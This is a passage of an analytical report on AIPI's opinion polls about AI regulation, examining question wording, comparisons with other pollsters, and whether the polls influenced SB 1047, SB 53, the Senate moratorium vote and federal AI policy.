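The questions on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, show how much responses depend on the alternative offered. AIPI described three policies for the respondent's own community: ban new data centers, allow them with no AI-specific rules, or allow them with guardrails on the AI systems inside. It then offered the policies in pairs.

When the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow construction. When the alternative had guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow construction. Support for the ban was 19 points lower in the second question, although the ban was worded identically. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who likes guardrails best and no rules least will choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second.

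The same thing happened, on a larger scale, with a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose the ban, or that only 21% did. AIPI reported both results and concluded that voters were rejecting the lack of rules more than asking for a ban, which seems right. A CBS News poll in September, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

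AIPI was less careful in its announcement, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), which reported "majority support" for a data center once it had guardrails. The only majority came from the third pairing, in which 73% chose guardrails and 6% chose no rules. Both options allowed the data center, so opponents had no way to reject it. In the one question where people could choose between guardrails and a ban, 47% chose guardrails, and Democrats split evenly at 44% each.

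The guardrails were also a broad package that could include safety and security requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. None of these addresses the usual complaints about data centers, which the Washington Examiner, in *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, listed as heavy resource use, pollution and higher energy bills. It is hard to know whether respondents wanted rules for AI or were responding to a list of attractive policies.

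AIPI wrote that it had tested some topics with "split-sample experiments", which randomly assign people different versions of a question. However, AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows about 1,007 answers to every policy question, so the same people answered all three on data centers. If AIPI asked them in the published order, respondents had just chosen guardrails over no rules before choosing between guardrails and a ban. Some may have repeated their answer to be consistent, and the 19-point fall could be smaller in a split sample.

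Other pollsters asked about local data centers without mentioning AI rules. Gallup found in March that about 71% were opposed and 27% in favor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,330 adults in February and March and let people say they were neutral. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neutral. AIPI's 57% is between the two opposition figures, and people seem less likely to take a side when the pollster offers a neutral option.

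### Easy agreement

AIPI's highest figures came from three agree-or-disagree statements. Respondents agreed by 86% to 6% that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Agreement was 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

Questions in this form tend to inflate agreement, but careless answering can't explain much of these results. If one respondent in ten had agreed with everything, removing those people would lower the 86% only to about 84%. A bigger problem is that the statements gave no reason to disagree. People argue about whether a reliable off switch is technically possible, who should control it and what it would cost, but hardly anyone argues that a powerful AI system should be impossible to turn off. AIPI acknowledged that its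 question did not specify a mechanism. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act, so a person who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

AIPI also overstated its results among Republicans, claiming in a heading of the report that "every oversight measure tested clears 65%." The chart below the heading shows eight measures with support between 66% and 77%, but it omits government-led standards (61%), required review (62%), drug-style review (64%) and shared international standards, which 49% of Republicans supported and 33% opposed. The report gives the 61% and 49% figures one page earlier. The margin of error for the 339 Republicans is about seven points after weighting, so the gap between 61% and 65% could easily be chance. The choice of measures still matters, because half of those on the chart concern foreign adversaries,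 cybersecurity or whistleblowers, while most of the omitted ones would give the government more authority over companies.

The results on state laws can also be summarized in different ways. Half of respondents wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress passed a law, 20% wanted to let states set their own rules, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. AIPI added the first two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But a supporter of federal preemption, under which national rules replace state ones, could add the first and third groups and claim 66% support. The poll is good evidence that most people oppose barring states from regulating AI before Congress passes a law, but it doesn't settle what most would want afterward.

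### Pollsters without a policy to promote

Critics also suspect sponsors other than AIPI of using polls to make arguments. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused the polling firm Blue Rose Research of "polling as propaganda". One way to test the objection is to see whether pollsters with no stake in AI policy get the same results.

Other pollsters' results match AIPI's on the general mood. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults, depending on the wording, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The figure was 64% in the AP-NORC poll in October, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). AIPI's 72% from 2023 would fit in that range, but it may have been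 high for the time, since the AIMS survey found 49% that year. The share of AIPI's respondents who were more concerned than excited did not rise. It was 62% in July 2023 and 56% in June 2026, though AIPI changed panels in between.

Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in March about the pace of AI and offered "the right pace" as an answer. In response, 57% said AI was moving too fast, 26% said it was moving at the right pace and 2% said it was too slow. In the same survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, so some of those who thought AI was moving too fast were not pessimistic about it.

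Independent polling also supports AIPI's more alarming findings. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, close to AIPI's 76% in 2023. It also found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. AIPI's newer questions about bioweapons and foreign enemies therefore appealed to the more common fear.

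Most Americans still seem to favor regulating AI after hearing arguments against it. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's CISSM reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. But majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals it tested.

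AIPI's claim that "partisan differences are negligible" has weaker support. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. AIPI had found more Republicans for shared international standards than against them, in a question that compared the standards to agreements on aviation safety and did not offer acting alone as an option. Also in May, Politico reported a poll in which Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, "even if it means fewer safeguards." No forced choice in AIPI's June survey stated the downside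 of caution so directly.

The oddest disagreement is about age. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, and called this the widest demographic split in its study. The Fox News poll of late 2025 found the reverse on a related question, with voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and over to favor a slower, more careful approach. Concern differs from a preference for caution, but the contrast is still surprising. Opt-in panels are known to be less reliable on young adults, and AIPI's younger respondents gave some puzzling answers. Only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, yet 32% opposed a bill requiring safety tests, compared with 10% of voters aged 35 to 49. Young voters may distrust government testing in particular, or too many of those on the panel may have answered carelessly.

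### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The steps were voluntary, and Trump called the accord "morally binding." According to its text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

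AIPI then reported that three in four likely voters supported the accord, including 88% of Republicans, 72% of independents and 60% of Democrats. The summary on its media page omits the polling dates, sample size and question wording, so this result deserves less trust than the June results.

The 28-point gap between the parties is larger than any on the policy questions in the June survey, where the widest was 17 points, on choosing a temporary ban over no regulation. The most likely reason is that the question named Trump. In June, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of his performance as president. When AIPI asked that month about a formal safety review that "White House officials" were considering, without naming Trump, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported it. Democrats may also have found a voluntary pledge too weak, since they were more supportive than Republicans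 of required review. Only an experiment that named Trump to half of the respondents could separate the two explanations. Most Democrats still backed an agreement signed by a president they overwhelmingly disliked, so its content must have influenced their answers.

In June, 65% had preferred required review and 22% voluntary review. If opinion had not changed and the samples were alike, at least 40% of voters both supported the voluntary accord and preferred mandatory review. Those views are consistent. People asked about the accord alone probably compared it with having no agreement, just as many accepted a data-center ban when the alternative was no rules. The 75% support for the accord is therefore poor evidence that voters thought a pledge was enough. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll published about a week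 after the signing found that most voters still wanted the government to write new AI regulations.

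## Whether the polls changed law or policy

AIPI planned to show lawmakers that most voters wanted caution on AI, so that lawmakers would see a political advantage in supporting it. Since 2024 a governor, the US Senate and a president have made decisions on issues close to those in its polls. Some of those decisions went the way its respondents wanted, but that does not show that the polls influenced them. The decision-makers may have had other reasons, seen other polls, or made up their minds before AIPI asked anyone.

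### The veto of SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 was AIPI's best opportunity to change law or policy. AIPI polled Californians about the bill four times between July and September 2024, and by the last poll the outcome depended on Governor Gavin Newsom alone.

The legislature's support owed little to those polls. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before AIPI ran any of them. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made the case for the bill in an analysis whose synopsis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies and cited no poll. The amended bill returned to the Senate in late August, after three AIPI polls had reported rising public support, and passed by a narrower 29 to 9.

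The amendments are a more direct test of the polls' influence. AIPI had announced that voters rejected Anthropic's proposed changes, but Senator Scott Wiener later accepted several of them. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to The American Prospect. Wiener was a very sympathetic reader of AIPI's polls, but he apparently thought a softer position from a leading AI company mattered more than the majority AIPI had found.

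Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention polls, and AIPI's results did not answer his objections, which were about the bill's design.

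The polls might still have made a veto look politically risky. Democrats wanted Newsom to sign the bill by 66% to 7% in July, according to *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024). But a third of all respondents had no opinion on what he should do, and nearly half said a representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote.

The bill's opponents were more visible. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes letters to lawmakers from Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders. The American Prospect reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and that the startup incubator Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist with close ties to him. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day.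 It is impossible to say how much any of this influenced him, but he began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor." The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but it does not set any particular safety standard for them to meet.

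The bill's supporters included Anthropic, labor groups and AI-safety groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047, was prepared to drop its opposition if lawmakers amended the bill. By the committee's September analysis, lawmakers had removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The details of SB 53 suggest that AIPI's polling did not shape the law. It went against the majorities reported in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* on four points. It required published plans instead of enforcing safety standards, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, sent incident reports to the state's existing emergency office instead of a dedicated division, and let companies redact trade secrets.

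The polls may have had a less direct influence as part of the fight over SB 1047, which may have made it hard for Newsom to do nothing. Wiener made a similar argument about the whole campaign in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety." He credited the bill's coalition, which ranged from Hollywood to youth activists, and the pressure on AI companies to be specific about safety. The release mentioned public polling only in its background notes.

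### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have denied states that regulated AI access to $500 million in federal funding. This result best matched AIPI's aims. In September 2024, its joint poll with Dean Ball had found that more Californians supported state action than opposed it if Congress did not act. But AIPI's question about whether to bar states from regulating AI, an idea only 16% of voters supported, dates from June 2026, almost a year after the Senate vote.

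Other organizations had more timely evidence. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported a survey of 1,022 voters in which 59% opposed the moratorium. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, and 52% of all voters said it made them less likely to support the whole budget bill. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, released the poll while the Senate was considering the bill. It had organized 77 groups to lobby congressional leaders. Some of the poll's questions, such as whether states should have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade," were as leading as any of AIPI's.

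Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, noted that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had also publicly opposed the moratorium. Their own survey that April had found 58% in favor of strict government regulation of AI. They wrote that the Senate vote was in line with public opinion "whatever motivated lawmakers", and the evidence supports little more than that. The House had passed the budget bill with a version of the moratorium in May, and the public is unlikely to have changed its mind in the six weeks between the two votes. Objections from Republican governors seem a likelier reason than public opinion for Republican senators to abandon a Republican proposal.

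The dispute continued after the vote. By April 2026, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) had counted two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, and the Trump administration was still pressing for a federal standard that would override them.

### Washington in June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, asking AI developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review. AIPI's large national survey began eight days later, so it could not have influenced the order. Voters in the survey preferred required review to voluntary review by almost three to one.

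AIPI's earlier results were too general to help an official choose between the two. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that four in five voters in closely fought districts wanted "regulatory guardrails", and a White House aide could reasonably have described a voluntary program in those words. In the same release, Mark Beall of AIPI's sister organization, the AI Policy Network, said that "we need AI legislation now." The order was not legislation, so on that point the administration did not do what AIPI's allies asked.

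The three bills on the security of AI chips were all still before Congress when AIPI polled on them on June 18, so the majorities it found could not yet be compared with an outcome. If the bills become law, it will be hard to attribute that to the polls. Support was highest among Republican respondents, whose party controlled both chambers at the time, and rivalry with China had already given Republican members of Congress a reason to restrict exports.

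### Who cited the polls

The closest a lawmaker came to citing AIPI was a statement from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. It said that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047 and that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support it. The statement did not name a pollster, but the claim about tech workers matches AIPI's July survey, so AIPI was probably the source. Wiener had introduced the bill months before AIPI polled on it, so he was using the numbers to defend a position he already held.

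Senator Bernie Sanders has used polls in the same way. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026) reports that he cited the 97% figure when he urged Congress to act. The figure is higher than any of AIPI's main results, so he probably took it from another pollster. Democrats who also criticize the administration still dismissed his proposed moratorium on new data centers as "China First" and "idiocy."

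No known hearing transcript, floor speech, bill analysis or lobbying filing records a decision-maker giving an AIPI poll as a reason for any of these decisions. There is also no known public evaluation of the polls' influence by Colson, by a funder or in a retrospective on AI-safety advocacy. The polls may still have had influence, because legislative staff read a good deal that they never cite, and an advocate who shows a poll to a senator in private leaves no public record.

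### Why a majority may not be enough

In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, so AIPI's argument to politicians may be getting stronger. But Blue Rose argued that debates about the details of regulation were "missing the point" for voters, who connected AI with jobs and the cost of living. In March 2026, 79% of its respondents were worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. A politician could respond to that worry without adopting any of the safety tests AIPI asks about.

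Public opinion can change the law when AI affects people more directly, as it does through data centers. On the day Trump signed his order, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers in their city. They did this through a ballot measure, so they didn't have to persuade a legislator.

Legislators often disregard majorities even when an issue matters to voters. Matsusaka (2026) found in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* that legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time when it conflicted with what citizens wanted. Those in competitive districts were no more likely than others to vote with their constituents. This weakens the rationale for AIPI's battleground polls, which was that candidates in close races would be more attentive to public opinion. AI policy may be a partial exception because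 it does not yet divide the parties as cleanly as older issues do, and legislators without a firm position have less to give up by following their constituents.

AIPI's contribution would be hard to isolate even if public opinion did sway a vote. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an AIPI poll from January 2024 alongside results in favor of regulation from many other pollsters, including Gallup and YouGov. The agreement makes the general finding more believable, but it also means that a senator would probably have heard the same thing without AIPI.

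### Two experiments on legislators

Political scientists have tested whether showing politicians poll results changes what they do. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special legislative session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the information changed votes.

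Legislators may also have passed the results on to colleagues, but the best evidence that a poll's influence spreads this way was withdrawn in 2016. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) reanalyzed the data and estimated that sharing had doubled the total effect. Coppock withdrew that conclusion after finding a coding error, which does not affect the original comparison between the two halves of the legislature.

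A larger project had a much more discouraging result. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought about prominent issues. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) describes the first of their two experiments in detail. That experiment covered eight issues, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and each legislator could see results for four of them, chosen at random. Some legislators got estimates for their own district. Others got a placebo, which was only the averages for their region of the country, a poor guide to opinion in any one district.

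After three rounds of emails and one of phone calls, 11% of the legislators had logged in. In the second experiment, only 2.3% did. A separate researcher later asked those who had logged in during the first experiment to estimate their constituents' support for each policy. Their estimates were off by an average of 17.5 percentage points on issues where they had seen district figures, 15.8 points where they had seen regional figures, and 17.9 points where they had seen no figures.

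Only 22% of those who logged in, roughly 57 people, answered the follow-up survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The low number of logins is a firmer finding. Kalla suggested that legislators may care more about influential constituents than the average one, or may take their positions from their national party. He also noted that the New Mexico study concerned a little-followed budget measure, on which legislators perhaps had less reason to resist what they learned.

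AI as an issue is closer to the New Mexico case, since many legislators have no settled position on it, but AIPI's method is closer to Kalla and Porter's. AIPI puts its results where politicians can find them, mostly in the press, but cannot make them look. It is also at a disadvantage because it is an advocate, while Kalla and Porter's data came from academics with no stake in the policies. Another disadvantage is that AIPI's headline figure for its House battlegrounds combined ten districts, while Kalla and Porter offered each legislator figures for a single district.

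The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, has come closer to the New Mexico design. In June 2026 it polled the districts of two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, whose bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide majorities against their plans. The New Mexico researchers had given each legislator information, but the Tech Oversight Project was also trying to embarrass the two members in public. Neither experiment tested whether public embarrassment works.
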